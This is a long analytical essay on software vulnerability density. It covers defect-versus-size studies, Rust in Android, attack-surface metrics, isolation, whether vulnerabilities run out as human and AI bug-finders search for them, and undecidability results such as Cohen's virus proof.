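Comparing parts of one program avoids some of the problems of comparing projects, since the same people wrote, tested and recorded everything. Norman Fenton and Niclas Ohlsson compared hundreds of modules in two releases of a large commercial system, with defects recorded at four stages of testing and use. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics*, Fenton's summary, reports that a module's length predicted its number of defects reasonably well but its defect density very poorly. Cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code, did no better than length. A few modules held most of the defects, and they were not simply the longest ones.

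Defects can increase with code size even if length predicts defect density poorly, though the poor prediction is sometimes cited as evidence against this. If every module had exactly the same density, longer modules would have more defects, but length would not predict density at all. Modules of similar length differed greatly in density, which does count against a fixed rate of defects per line.

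Fenton and Ohlsson found that almost all the defects detected in testing before release were in modules that then gave almost no trouble in use. A high defect density before release was more likely to mean thorough testing than bad code. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, repeated the study on five releases of a telecommunications system and also found that size was of little use for predicting which modules were prone to faults.

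Other researchers found that defects grow more slowly than code. Bugayenko quotes Basili and Perricone, who were surprised in 1984 that larger modules had fewer errors for their size, and Koru and colleagues, who saw the same pattern in Mozilla, Eclipse and two other programs. Bellovin's argument about pairs of lines suggests the opposite. One possible reason for the pattern is that some defects arise where modules meet, for example when one module makes a wrong assumption about the values another will pass to it. *Module Size & Defect Density* (Malaiya, 2000) models this effect. Dividing a program into smaller modules creates more of these boundaries, so it introduces some defects even as it spares the programmer from considering Bellovin's 100 million pairs of lines.

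The way density is calculated could also explain why short modules have higher defect densities. Density is defects divided by length, so it would be higher in short modules even if the number of defects had nothing to do with length. Malaiya lists earlier work by Rosenberg, who called the correlation between size and density misleading.

The evidence for vulnerabilities is thinner because there are fewer of them. *Is complexity really the enemy of software security?* (2008), by Yonghee Shin and Laurie Williams, compared nine measures of complexity with security problems in Mozilla's JavaScript engine. The strongest correlation was 0.30, which corresponds to 9% of the variation. Shin's companion study, *An empirical model to predict security vulnerabilities using code complexity metrics*, found that such measures raised few false alarms but missed many vulnerable places.

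Shin, Meneely and colleagues got better results in a larger study, *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, which examined Firefox and the Red Hat Linux kernel, each with over two million lines of code. Besides complexity, they measured how often files changed and how developers worked together. Of 28 measures, 24 distinguished vulnerable files from the rest, and a model combining all three kinds identified over 80% of the vulnerable files while wrongly flagging less than 25% of the others. Because under 1.4% of files were vulnerable, false alarms could still far outnumber correct ones. In 1,000 files with 14 vulnerable ones, a model that identified 80% of those and wrongly flagged 25% of the rest would flag about 11 vulnerable files and 250 harmless ones.

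The same study weakly supports Percival. Compared with picking files at random, the models reduced the number of files engineers had to inspect by at least 71%, but the number of lines by as little as 28%. The flagged files were the long ones, so much of what complexity measures detect is probably just length.

Studies of whole projects tend to give more support to the simple rule that more code means more flaws. Modelo-Howard's *Symposium Summary* of a talk by Ronald Ritchey cites a Coverity report that found a strong linear relation between lines and faults in 250 open-source projects. Such a relation is easy to find when projects vary greatly in size. If the largest is a thousand times the size of the smallest, size will affect the fault count far more than a tenfold difference in density. Ritchey also cited a study of the operating system OpenBSD that found no correlation, and a Microsoft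 manager's report that Windows Vista had more code than Windows XP but half the vulnerabilities. Microsoft had an interest in reporting that result, but it also knew both products best.

### What the counters count

A 1988 engineering standard, quoted by Bugayenko, warns that a low defect density can mean either a good product or a poor inspection. The forks of OpenSSL show how misleading a low count can be. After Heartbleed, two teams copied OpenSSL's code and developed their own versions, LibreSSL and BoringSSL. From 2010 to 2020, the official database listed 153 CVEs for OpenSSL, six for LibreSSL and one for BoringSSL. Blessing and colleagues checked the projects' own records and source code. They found that of 59 vulnerabilities that were in OpenSSL before the split and came to light after both forks had been released, 44 affected LibreSSL and 35 affected BoringSSL. Densities computed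 from the database would have made BoringSSL look almost free of vulnerabilities.

Age distorts the counts as well. Bernstein puts the chance that someone discovers a given bug at about 20% a year. At that rate, people will have found 20% of a program's original bugs after one year, 67% after five and 89% after ten. Two programs written equally well will then differ more than fourfold in apparent density if one is a year old and the other ten. The timing leak KyberSlash, which could give away secret keys, sat in the official code for ML-KEM's predecessor, Kyber, from 2017 to late 2023. (Whether bugs eventually run out is a separate question, and a steady 20% may be too simple.)

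Defect density depends on how both lines and defects are counted. Blessing and colleagues counted the net change in lines between releases, leaving out comments, blank lines and header files. By that method, a release that replaced 20,000 old lines with 20,000 new ones would have added no code, and any vulnerabilities in it would have an infinite density. Bugayenko counts every issue that anyone filed, and so computes 40 to 68 issues per KLOC for five of his own projects and 227 for a sixth, a style sheet of about 1,000 lines.

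Published defect densities range from under one to over 200 per thousand lines of code (KLOC). Much of that spread comes from differences in how defects are counted, but some reflects real differences in density, most clearly when the programming language changes.

### Rust in Android

Google began writing parts of Android in Rust, a memory-safe alternative to C and C++. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that Android contains about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability. It was a buffer overflow in an image-decoding library, and engineers caught it before release. That is a rate of 0.2 per million lines, compared with Google's historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. Google describes the reduction as more than 1,000-fold, although these two figures give 5,000-fold.

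The Rust rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single find. The usual 95% range for one observed event goes up to about 5.6 events, which would be 1.1 per million lines, still some 900 times below the figure for C and C++. The Rust code is also young. If it is two years old on average and Bernstein's 20% holds, people have found about a third of its vulnerabilities, which would shrink the gap threefold. Google's figure for C and C++ is also high compared with other projects such as Ubuntu, which had 0.4 CVEs of all kinds per KLOC. Even with all these corrections, the rate for C and C++ is still hundreds of times higher, more than any plausible difference in how hard people looked would explain.

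Rust programmers can mark a block of code as unsafe, which lifts some of the compiler's safety checks. About 4% of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in such blocks. If those lines were as dangerous as C, Google should have expected around 200 vulnerabilities in them. Vander Stoep suggests it helps that the compiler still runs its other checks, that reviewers pay extra attention to unsafe code, and that programmers wrap it so they can reason about each piece separately, but admits that Google doesn't know for sure.

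Rust removes only one class of defect, memory-safety errors, and in 2025 these fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. KyberSlash, for example, was a timing flaw in Kyber code whose memory accesses were all correct. The code divided a number that depended on the secret key by a fixed number. On some processors, the time a division takes depends on the number being divided, so an attacker who timed the code could work out the key. In 2026, RustCrypto, a set of cryptographic libraries written in Rust, was among the projects that announced bugs in their code for ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant method for digital signatures.

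Bellovin describes another kind of flaw, called SQL injection. A program builds a database command by placing the user's text between quotation marks. A user who types a quotation mark followed by more SQL can change the command the database runs. Again, no memory error occurs. Here too, a change of tools can remove the whole class of flaws, if the program passes the user's text to the database separately from the command.

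The evidence that Rust reduces defects in general is weaker. Google's engineers rolled back medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as similar changes in C++, and reviewed them about 25% faster. Many of the engineers write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, but they may choose Rust for easier jobs. If the rollback rate reflects ordinary defects, Rust reduces those perhaps fourfold, far less than it reduces memory errors.

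### Code that AI writes

Most studies of AI-written code have measured something other than defect density. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write 392 small server programs, tested whether each worked, and then attacked it. On average, they could exploit about half of the programs that worked. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure describes the models of early 2025, not current ones. It also can't be converted to vulnerabilities per KLOC or compared with results for human programmers, who did not attempt the same tasks.

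A lower defect density would not necessarily mean fewer defects. If AI halves the rate of defects and triples the amount of code, the total number of defects rises by half. Bernstein leaves open whether AI will speed up finding flaws more than creating them.

### Measuring the attack surface

Some parts of a large system are more exposed to attack than others. Microsoft tried to measure this exposure with its Relative Attack Surface Quotient, which adds up weighted points of entry. In Bellovin's examples, an open network socket counts 1.0, a badly protected shared file 0.9, and a badly protected local file 0.2, since an attacker must already be on the machine to use it. A program with two sockets, one such shared file and five such local files scores 2 + 0.9 + 1 = 3.9. Microsoft did not allow a subsystem's score to rise, and its security group could stop a product from shipping.

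In *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011), Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing made the idea more systematic by counting three kinds of resource: methods (the functions that outsiders can reach), channels (such as network connections) and data items (such as files). Each resource contributes its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to reach it. A method's damage potential depends on the rights it runs with, and the effort depends on the access an attacker must first obtain.

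Take an invented server for sharing photographs, with invented weights:

| Method | Damage potential | Effort | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload a picture | runs as administrator: 5 | open to anyone: 1 | 5 |
| Delete an album | runs as ordinary user: 3 | needs an account: 3 | 1 |
| Back up the disk | runs as administrator: 5 | needs an administrator's password: 5 | 1 |

The methods contribute 7. Two network connections open to anyone might contribute 1 each, and a settings file that only administrators can change might contribute 5/5 = 1. The attack surface is the triple (7, 2, 1). If the upload routine ran with an ordinary user's rights, its contribution would drop from 5 to 3. If it also required an account, its contribution would drop to 1 and the total for methods to 3, while the server's features and bugs would stay the same.

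The weights are judgements, so the numbers are useful only for comparing similar systems or successive versions of the same system, and they do not measure defects. Heartbleed illustrates the limits of both metrics. Heartbeat messages travel over a connection that is already open, so adding the heartbeat extension would not have changed Microsoft's count of sockets. Manadhata and Wing's metric would have included one more method that strangers can reach, among many others. Neither metric could have shown that this method was missing a check.

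### Switching features off

In *Most Websites Don't Need to Vibrate*, Snyder, Taylor and Kanich (2017) tested whether removing unused features from web browsers would remove vulnerabilities. They examined 74 standards that give websites extra abilities, such as drawing three-dimensional graphics or making a phone vibrate. For each standard, they estimated the benefit from the number of sites that stopped working properly without it, and the security risk from past CVEs, the amount of code, and published attacks. Blocking 15 of the 74 avoided 52% of the code paths linked to past CVEs and 50% of the code they had attributed to the standards, while 94.7% of the sites they measured worked as before.

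Half the code contained about half the vulnerabilities, which is close to what a constant density predicts. The result also suggests that a browser maker could remove much of the risk while breaking only 5% of sites, though that would still affect many users, who could switch to a competitor.

The forks of OpenSSL are a second test, in which developers actually deleted code. OpenSSL had 269,179 lines at the time of Heartbleed. LibreSSL's developers cut about 60,000 and BoringSSL's about 180,000, mostly support for old systems, ciphers and protocols. Blessing and colleagues checked how many of the 59 vulnerabilities not yet discovered at that point were removed by these cuts.

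| Fork | Code removed | Vulnerabilities removed | Per KLOC removed | Per KLOC kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibreSSL | 22% | 15 of 59 (25%) | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| BoringSSL | about 70% | 24 of 59 (41%) | 0.13 | 0.39 |

They describe this as a linear correspondence. It fits LibreSSL, but in BoringSSL the retained code had about three times as many known vulnerabilities per line as the deleted code. Perhaps mistakes matter most in the core of the library because it handles every connection, or perhaps people look there more. If Percival is right that bugs survive longest in code that seldom runs, the deleted code also contained many undiscovered vulnerabilities, and 41% understates the share removed. In either case, deleting two-thirds of the library removed less than two-thirds of its known vulnerabilities, because the core had to stay.

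All three libraries grew steadily after the split, and by 2020 LibreSSL was roughly as large as OpenSSL had been when Heartbleed was disclosed.

### Isolation

Users rarely let engineers remove features, so the other approach is to limit what a compromised feature can reach, as Bernstein proposed for unpacking pictures. Under the principle of *least privilege*, each part of a system gets only the rights it needs. Bellovin applies this to browsers. Interpreting a web page is complicated and the page may come from an enemy, so it should be done in its own sandboxed process, away from the user's files. Copying the finished pixels to the screen and passing on clicks is simple. Each site should also have its own process, so that one site cannot read another's data.

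Isolation can let a program's features grow faster than its exposure to attack. If a browser has 5 million lines of code inside its sandbox and 50,000 lines that enforce the sandbox's boundary, all with one vulnerability per thousand lines, it has 5,000 vulnerabilities inside and 50 in the boundary. An attacker who wants the user's files needs one of each. Doubling the features doubles the vulnerabilities inside the sandbox, but the boundary still has 50.

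Fifty vulnerabilities are still plenty for an attacker, however. Vander Stoep argues that where vulnerabilities in Android are dense, attackers can chain several together to get through otherwise sound defences. Isolation therefore helps most when the boundary is very small or its code is unusually good. At the rate Google measured for Rust, 50,000 lines would contain 0.01 memory-safety vulnerabilities on average, although other kinds of mistake in the boundary would remain.

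A sound boundary can also let too much through. Bellovin's example is a login server that keeps its passwords in a database on a separate machine. If the login server can send the database any query, an attacker who takes it over can retrieve the whole table, so the separation adds little protection. A better database would only check whether a given name, password and security code are valid, and could limit how often these checks are made. Each such division also adds another machine, another interface to get right, and a new way for logins to fail.

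Some components need dangerous rights to do their work. OpenSSL had to use the server's private key, so Heartbleed could expose it. A separate process could have held the key and used it to sign or decrypt on request without releasing it, as Bellovin recommends for keys in general. That would have protected the key from Heartbleed, but not users' passwords, which passed through the process that leaked.

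Isolating code can give people a reason to stop worrying about its size. In 1994 Bellovin and Bill Cheswick argued that most computers ran too many programs that were too large to be secure, and that the only solution was to put those computers behind a firewall, a machine that filters the traffic reaching them. Firewalls were small and simple then, but Bellovin noted in 2020 that they no longer were.

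## Whether the supply of vulnerabilities can run out

Engineers can leave out features and isolate risky code, but most security work consists of finding and fixing vulnerabilities one at a time. How much each fix helps depends on how many vulnerabilities there are. In 2014, soon after Heartbleed, Americans were debating whether the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, should report the vulnerabilities it finds or keep them for attacks. Schneier (2014) wrote in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that the answer depends on whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, each fix removes one that China or a criminal gang may already know about. If they are plentiful, the Americans and the Chinese will mostly find different ones, so fixing those the Americans find does little to hinder other attackers.

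Schneier thought that vulnerabilities were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others, so two people would often find the same one. Heartbleed was in OpenSSL for two years before two researchers independently discovered it within two days of each other. He therefore wanted the government to fix almost every vulnerability it found.

Later writers usually ask whether vulnerabilities are "sparse or dense". The answer matters because, as Geer (2015) wrote in *The Undiscovered*, removing one vulnerability out of six is a real improvement, but removing one out of 6,000 has no detectable value.

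### Why testing yields less and less

Engineers have long used *reliability-growth models* to estimate how many faults a program still has. These models predict future failures from past ones, assuming that someone fixes each fault after it appears. In one of the simplest, the Goel-Okumoto model, a program starts with N faults, all equally easy to find, and discoveries arrive at the rate Nbe^(−bt), where t is time and b measures how quickly people find faults. If a program has 100 faults and people find half of the remaining ones every 2.5 years, they will find 24 in the first year and two in the tenth.

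Large programs usually do worse than this. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999), Brady, Anderson and Ball set out to explain the K/t rule seen in IBM's mainframes. Part of their result follows from a short calculation. Suppose a bug makes a fraction E of random tests fail. The chance that it survives t tests is e^(−Et), so it adds Ee^(−Et) on average to the remaining failure rate. Testers have almost certainly caught a bug that often causes failures, and a bug that very rarely causes them adds little. The largest contribution, about 0.37/t, comes from a bug with E = 1/t. A program that started with N bugs therefore has an expected failure rate of at most 0.37N/t, whatever the failure rates of the individual bugs. For 1,000 bugs and a million tests, the bound is one failure in about 2,700 tests.

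Brady and colleagues reached a ceiling of this form by treating 1/t as a temperature and using the mathematics of heat. They also argued that large systems stay close to the ceiling, which is harder to establish. This requires bugs spread evenly across degrees of difficulty, with about as many that make one test in 100,000 fail as one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in testing then removes one group and leaves the next. Anderson's imaginary program with a million equally hard bugs also obeys the ceiling, but its failure rate eventually drops far below it. IBM's records fit the even spread over several orders of magnitude, so K/t describes some large commercial products well, though not every program has to follow it.

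The same analysis explains a common experience in software companies. A team tests a program until failures become rare and passes it to another tester, who quickly finds several important bugs. The failure rate under the first team's tests gave almost no information about how the program would behave under different kinds of test.

### Five operating systems

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla looked for signs that vulnerabilities were running out. He counted how many people found in four operating systems (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0) in each quarter after each system's release. None showed a statistically significant decline. He then pooled 1,391 vulnerabilities from many programs and made several assumptions that exaggerate depletion. Even so, people took about 2.5 years to find half the stock, and the data were also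 consistent with a constant rate of discovery.

Rescorla concluded that publishing vulnerabilities might do more harm than good. An announcement sets off attacks on everyone who is slow to install the fix. Call the cost of these attacks C_pub, and the cost of secret attacks before an announcement C_priv. If criminals would otherwise rediscover the vulnerability with probability p, publishing it pays only when

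p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

With p at 10%, the secret attacks would have to do more than nine times as much damage as the public ones for publishing to be worthwhile. If vulnerabilities are effectively unlimited, p is close to zero and publishing is almost never worthwhile.

These data only weakly support such a strong conclusion. FreeBSD 4.0 had only 39 known vulnerabilities, about three a quarter, so noise could easily hide a real decline. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* also points out that the database Rescorla used often misdated vulnerabilities, and that reliability-growth models assume the program barely changes and the search effort stays steady. Ozment traced flaws through the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. Two models fitted the result, and both indicated depletion.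 He also found that people had often rediscovered vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products within a fairly short time, which contradicts the assumption that p is negligible.

Ozment later added a correction to the first page of the paper. A larger data set showed that the supply of vulnerabilities in OpenBSD starts to run down later, and does so more slowly, than he had reported, although the rate of discovery does fall.

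Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* has a larger data set, covering OpenBSD for seven and a half years from May 1998. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, 87 were already in the code at the start. People reported 58 of these old vulnerabilities in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Half of the old vulnerabilities reported took at least 2.6 years to be reported. That figure is close to Rescorla's best case, and to the half-life of about three years that Bernstein's 20% a year implies.

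How many remained is much less clear, because the same record fits both a nearly exhausted supply and an unlimited one. Geer describes a method biologists use to estimate a population from the animals they catch and remove. If each search catches the same share of what is left, then 58 finds followed by 28 imply an original stock of 58²/(58 − 28), or about 112, with 26 still hidden. Ozment and Schechter fitted a different model and estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old vulnerabilities, which would leave about 42. But in its standard form their model has no final total, because its discovery rate eventually falls as K/t and the cumulative number of finds grows without limit. Extending their published rates by another seven and a half years gives about 50 more vulnerabilities, which exceeds the estimated 42.

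Nobody measured how hard people were searching, either. If researchers lost interest in old OpenBSD code, discoveries would fall even if the supply of vulnerabilities had not shrunk. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of vulnerability fixes in Mozilla's software and the Tomcat web server rose and fell with the number of people committing them. Changes in the number of fixes over time can therefore mostly reflect changes in staffing.

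The trend in OpenBSD continued. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. They concluded that both became more secure with age, but that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. Old code seems to improve slowly as people fix it, while each release adds new mistakes.

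### Counting frogs

A better estimate needs two searches of the same thing. To count the frogs in a pond, a biologist catches n₁ of them, marks them and lets them go. A week later the biologist catches n₂ frogs and finds that m of them have marks. If the second catch is a fair sample, the marked share of the catch matches the marked share of the pond, so m/n₂ = n₁/N and

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

This method is called *capture-recapture*. In Geer's example, a biologist marks 41 frogs, later catches 62, and finds that six of them are marked, which gives an estimated population of about 424. A correction for small samples lowers the estimate to 377. The method assumes that the population stays the same between catches, that marked frogs mix freely with the rest, and that every frog is equally easy to catch.

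Capture-recapture can be applied to vulnerabilities by comparing what two independent teams or tools find. A large overlap suggests that they have found most of the vulnerabilities, while a small one suggests that many remain undiscovered. Researchers at Bell Labs tried the method on design reviews in the early 1990s, but Geer knew of nobody who had used it to estimate the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities.

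Google has since published figures that allow a rough attempt. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that look for bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs, and BigSleep uses a language model to review new code and write test cases for any bugs it finds. From April to September 2026, Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities that led to a fix and BigSleep found 45, with an overlap of 25%. Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate the overlap. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the estimated overlap was roughly 60%.

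The estimated total depends on what the overlap is a share of.

| Overlap as a share of | Total if 25% | Total if 60% |
|---|---|---|
| all distinct vulnerabilities | about 100 | 54 |
| BigSleep's 45 | 148 | 62 |
| Fuzzilli's 37 | 180 | 75 |

In the first row, 25% means that about 16 vulnerabilities were in both sets. Together, the two tools found 66 distinct vulnerabilities and missed about 36. At 60%, they missed only about three. However, the 60% comes from a different set of bugs and a different question, whether each tool could have found what the other reported, so combining it with the 37 and 45 is only hypothetical.

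These totals cover only roughly six months of changes to V8, not all its vulnerabilities, because both tools look for bugs in newly added code. Fuzzilli picks up most changes within hours, while BigSleep runs once a day. Once an engineer fixes a bug that one tool reported, the other can no longer find it, which reduces the overlap between their findings and makes the estimated total too high.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose a program has 200 vulnerabilities, and two tools each have an even chance of finding any of the same 100 and no chance of finding the rest. Each tool finds about 50, about 25 of these are found by both, and the formula gives 50 × 50 / 25 = 100. The estimate omits the 100 that neither tool can find. Even among the vulnerabilities that both tools can find, some are easy for both, which raises the overlap and lowers the estimate further.

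V8's two tools probably miss some of the same vulnerabilities, because both send their reports through a system that sorts crashes, and many vulnerabilities never cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

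Deciding which reports describe the same bug is also difficult. Of the 178 Fuzzilli reports classed as vulnerabilities in the raw data, 37 remained after Groß removed duplicates and reports that led to no fix. In one case, a single bug had probably produced two crashes with slightly different traces, which the system filed as separate bugs.

The security company Echo ran a similar comparison with three language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the models found 121 distinct potential issues in three open-source projects. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three. These numbers closely fit a total of 288 issues, with each model having a one-in-six chance of finding any given issue, which would leave 167 that none of them found. The fit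 does not prove this assumption, and Echo counted potential issues, not confirmed vulnerabilities. But fixing everything reported by any one of these models would still have left most of the 121 issues in place.

When a search finds nothing, there is no overlap to calculate. Spring (2023) argues in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that running a fuzzer for 300 hours without finding a vulnerability gives little or no evidence about what remains. This is slightly too pessimistic. If the fuzzer draws its inputs at random, the 300 hours imply with 95% confidence that it would find fewer than one vulnerability per 100 hours if it kept going. But the result applies only to that fuzzer, and the software may still contain vulnerabilities that the fuzzer can't find.

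### The theoretical case for "always more"

Spring argues that every piece of modern deployed software has more vulnerabilities to find. Spring rejects the formal meaning of "dense", which applies to fractions because there is always another fraction between any two, since vulnerabilities have no natural order and so one cannot be between two others. The remaining question is whether there is always another vulnerability to find.

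The main argument uses the halting problem. Suppose a function v takes any program, any input and a number that labels one of the program's states, and correctly reports whether that state is secure. Spring argues that defining v properly requires knowing how many states the program will pass through. That number is finite only if the program halts, so v would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist.

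If the argument works, it shows that no single method can list the insecure states of every program. It does not show that any particular program has even one insecure state. A program that prints the letter "a" forever never halts, yet it may have no vulnerabilities. Spring also mistakenly treats "undecidable" as if it meant "uncountable". Every program is a finite string of symbols, so there are only countably many programs. An algorithm can even list all the programs that halt, by running every program a few steps at a time and writing down each one that stops, but no algorithm can determine which programs will never appear on the list.

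Spring's practical argument is that real systems have far too many states to check one by one, and that a network connection lets a program exchange unlimited data with the outside world. But a program can have an enormous number of states and very few mistakes. Spring concludes that it is worth investing in fast patching and in systems that can survive a break-in. That advice is sound even without the argument about states, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities remain and these measures help whether there are many or few.

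In *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026), Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos designed a C program, the Vulnerability Factory, that has infinitely many vulnerabilities. Each round, it generates a module with five flaws from templates, so there are 5k flaws after k rounds. They argue that each flaw qualifies for its own CVE, partly because a researcher can identify the flaws in one module without looking at any other.

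Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos argue that their program would still have infinitely many vulnerabilities if some of the flaws didn't deserve a CVE, because removing any finite number from an infinite set leaves an infinite set. Even if a whole template failed the CVE rules, the other four would still produce 4k flaws. To refute this, a critic would have to reject all but finitely many of the flaws. They also show that no program can have more than a countable infinity of vulnerabilities, so theirs already has the maximum.

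The proof is compatible with the observation that a finite program has only finitely many places to make a mistake. The factory contains five faulty templates, and correcting them would stop the supply. The number of vulnerabilities is infinite only if each consequence of a mistake counts as a separate vulnerability and the machine never runs out of memory, which no real machine can do. A vulnerability total therefore means little until someone has decided what counts as one vulnerability. The proof gives no information about how many mistakes Firefox contains. Firefox was not written to generate flaws, and its supply of vulnerabilities has to be measured.

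### The surge of 2026

Early in 2026 Mozilla fixed 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox that one of Anthropic's Claude models had found. The next search, with Mythos Preview, led to the 271 fixes in Firefox 150, released on 21 April. The formula that gave 112 for OpenBSD doesn't work for these two counts, because it assumes two equally thorough searches and the second model was much better than the first. It gives 22²/(22 − 271), an impossible initial total of about minus two vulnerabilities. CVE counts can hide such a jump in discoveries, because Mozilla's advisories often group many memory-safety bugs under a single CVE number.

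Microsoft's monthly patch counts also rose, from 169 CVEs in April and 118 in May to 571 in June and 622 in July, according to WeLiveSecurity (2026). Only 208 of June's CVEs were in Microsoft's own products, so part of the increase may come from what the total includes. In November, the technology site Clubic reported that over 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded across all software since January, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of this surge to AI. It also found that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, so the number exploited has doubled along with the total.

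Past rates of vulnerability discovery have been a poor guide to future rates. In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, notes that people tend to assume vulnerabilities will keep turning up at the same rate as before. Gaynor remembers this assumption failing when fuzzers began keeping the inputs that reached new parts of a program. Almost any code that read a complicated file format then turned out to have vulnerabilities.

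### Backlog, depth and new code

The surge could mean that defenders are clearing a finite backlog. In that case, repeated searches of unchanged code should find fewer and fewer vulnerabilities. This happened with OpenBSD's old code over years of human searching, and Mozilla expects it to happen with Firefox under AI searching. Many finds in one year fit this view, since a backlog that built up over decades can be discovered all at once. But so far the only evidence is the rise itself, which every explanation predicts.

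Better tools may instead be reaching bugs that no earlier tool could find, in which case each new tool should find a fresh batch in code that people had already searched. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes this happening to radare2, a free program for taking other programs apart, with over a million lines of code. Its maintainer, pancake, had used fuzzing and code analysis for years, and early in 2026 had fixed every bug reported by OpenAI's AI vulnerability finder, Daybreak. In the autumn Anthropic's scanner delivered 372 more reports, and pancake found no false positives among them. Anthropic's scanner need not have searched more deeply than Daybreak, since Echo's results suggest that two equally good models can find mostly different bugs. Brady and colleagues' argument about a fresh tester would also have predicted a new batch. Either way, fixing every bug that one tool reported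 did not mean that radare2 was running out of vulnerabilities.

New code also adds new vulnerabilities. Even if most of the vulnerabilities in Groß's comparison turned up in both sets, the two tools found about 50 in V8 in six months, mainly by monitoring new changes. That is around 100 a year in one part of one browser, at a company with some of the best testing in the world. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) warns that AI-written code is introducing vulnerabilities into finished products at an alarming rate.

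Fixes can also add to the problem. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models to repair six serious vulnerabilities and found that few of the patches fully worked. The patches often blocked only some routes to a flaw, and sometimes they changed what the program did. The researchers chose complicated cases, so the failure rate for ordinary bugs is probably lower.

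All three processes are probably at work, in proportions that differ from program to program. In a debate about Schneier's question, Robert Graham, writing for Errata Security (2016), proposed that "vulns are sparse, but code is dense". People can secure a particular program such as OpenSSL or Chrome by searching it hard and fixing what they find, but the world has so much software, and it changes so fast, that these efforts hardly affect the total number of vulnerabilities. Graham cited the price of attacks as evidence. In 2016 a way into an iPhone could earn a hacker $1 million, while 15 years earlier the NSA didn't need to pay for Windows vulnerabilities because they were so easy to find.

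This is a good short answer, but developments in 2026 call for two amendments. How sparse vulnerabilities appear depends on the tools used to find them, and a language model can find many in a program where fuzzers found almost none. Chrome is also a doubtful example, because its code changes constantly. The supply is most likely to run low in a program that stays small, changes slowly and is tested by its defenders with every available tool before attackers use those tools on it. A fair test would be to run one tool repeatedly on a fixed release, with equal effort each time, and then try a new tool. If the new tool also found very little, that would be evidence of a limit.

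For now, tools find vulnerabilities faster than many maintainers can fix them. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported that VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of vulnerabilities found by AI, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Radare2's security policy promises to disclose and fix every known vulnerability within 24 hours. When 372 reports arrived at one in the morning, the project had a single maintainer, who works on it as a hobby.

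## What undecidability rules out and what it leaves possible

Searching a program for vulnerabilities can show that it has one, but no amount of searching can show that none remain. Tools that analyze the code cannot always settle the question either, because the halting problem rules out a perfect checker for nearly every rule about what programs do, including rules about array bounds. Engineers can still get much of what they would want from a perfect checker.

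### From halting to security

The proof works like the one for array bounds. Suppose a program must never perform some forbidden action, such as deleting a user's files, and a checker always correctly labels programs "safe" or "unsafe". For any program M and input x, anyone could give the checker this program:

```
run M on x in a simulator that blocks M's effects on the outside world
perform the forbidden action
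```

The simulator keeps M from performing the action itself, so the two lines are unsafe exactly when M halts. A checker that was always correct would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

The proof applies to any forbidden action. It assumes that programs can simulate any other program, that time and memory are unlimited, and that the checker must answer correctly about every program. It fails if any of these assumptions is dropped.

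Fred Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) proves a similar result more directly. It defines a virus as a program that can modify other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Suppose a detector D can always tell whether a program is a virus. An attacker can write a program that runs D on its own code and infects another file only if D classifies it as "not a virus". If D classifies the program as a virus, it infects nothing and so is not one; if D classifies it as "not a virus", it infects a file and so is one, which means D is wrong in both cases. The proof assumes that the attacker can put a copy of D inside the program, which is realistic for any detector on sale.

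Cohen also showed that any particular virus can be detected and any particular detector can be evaded. His sample virus marks infected files with the first line 1234567, so refusing to run files that start with that line stops it. Changing the mark to 123456 gets it past that defence. Cohen's proof produces, for each detector, a program that the detector gets wrong. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2009), an online copy of a paper by two IBM researchers, shows that there are viruses no algorithm can detect, even under a looser definition of detection. The paper still predicts that the immediate effect on real virus detection will be small.

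Cohen's experiments may matter more than his theorem. In five attacks on a Unix computer, his virus gained all system rights in under an hour each time, and once in under five minutes. He avoided using any defect in the system. The virus spread because users ran each other's programs, as the system allowed, so a perfect bug-finder would not have stopped it.

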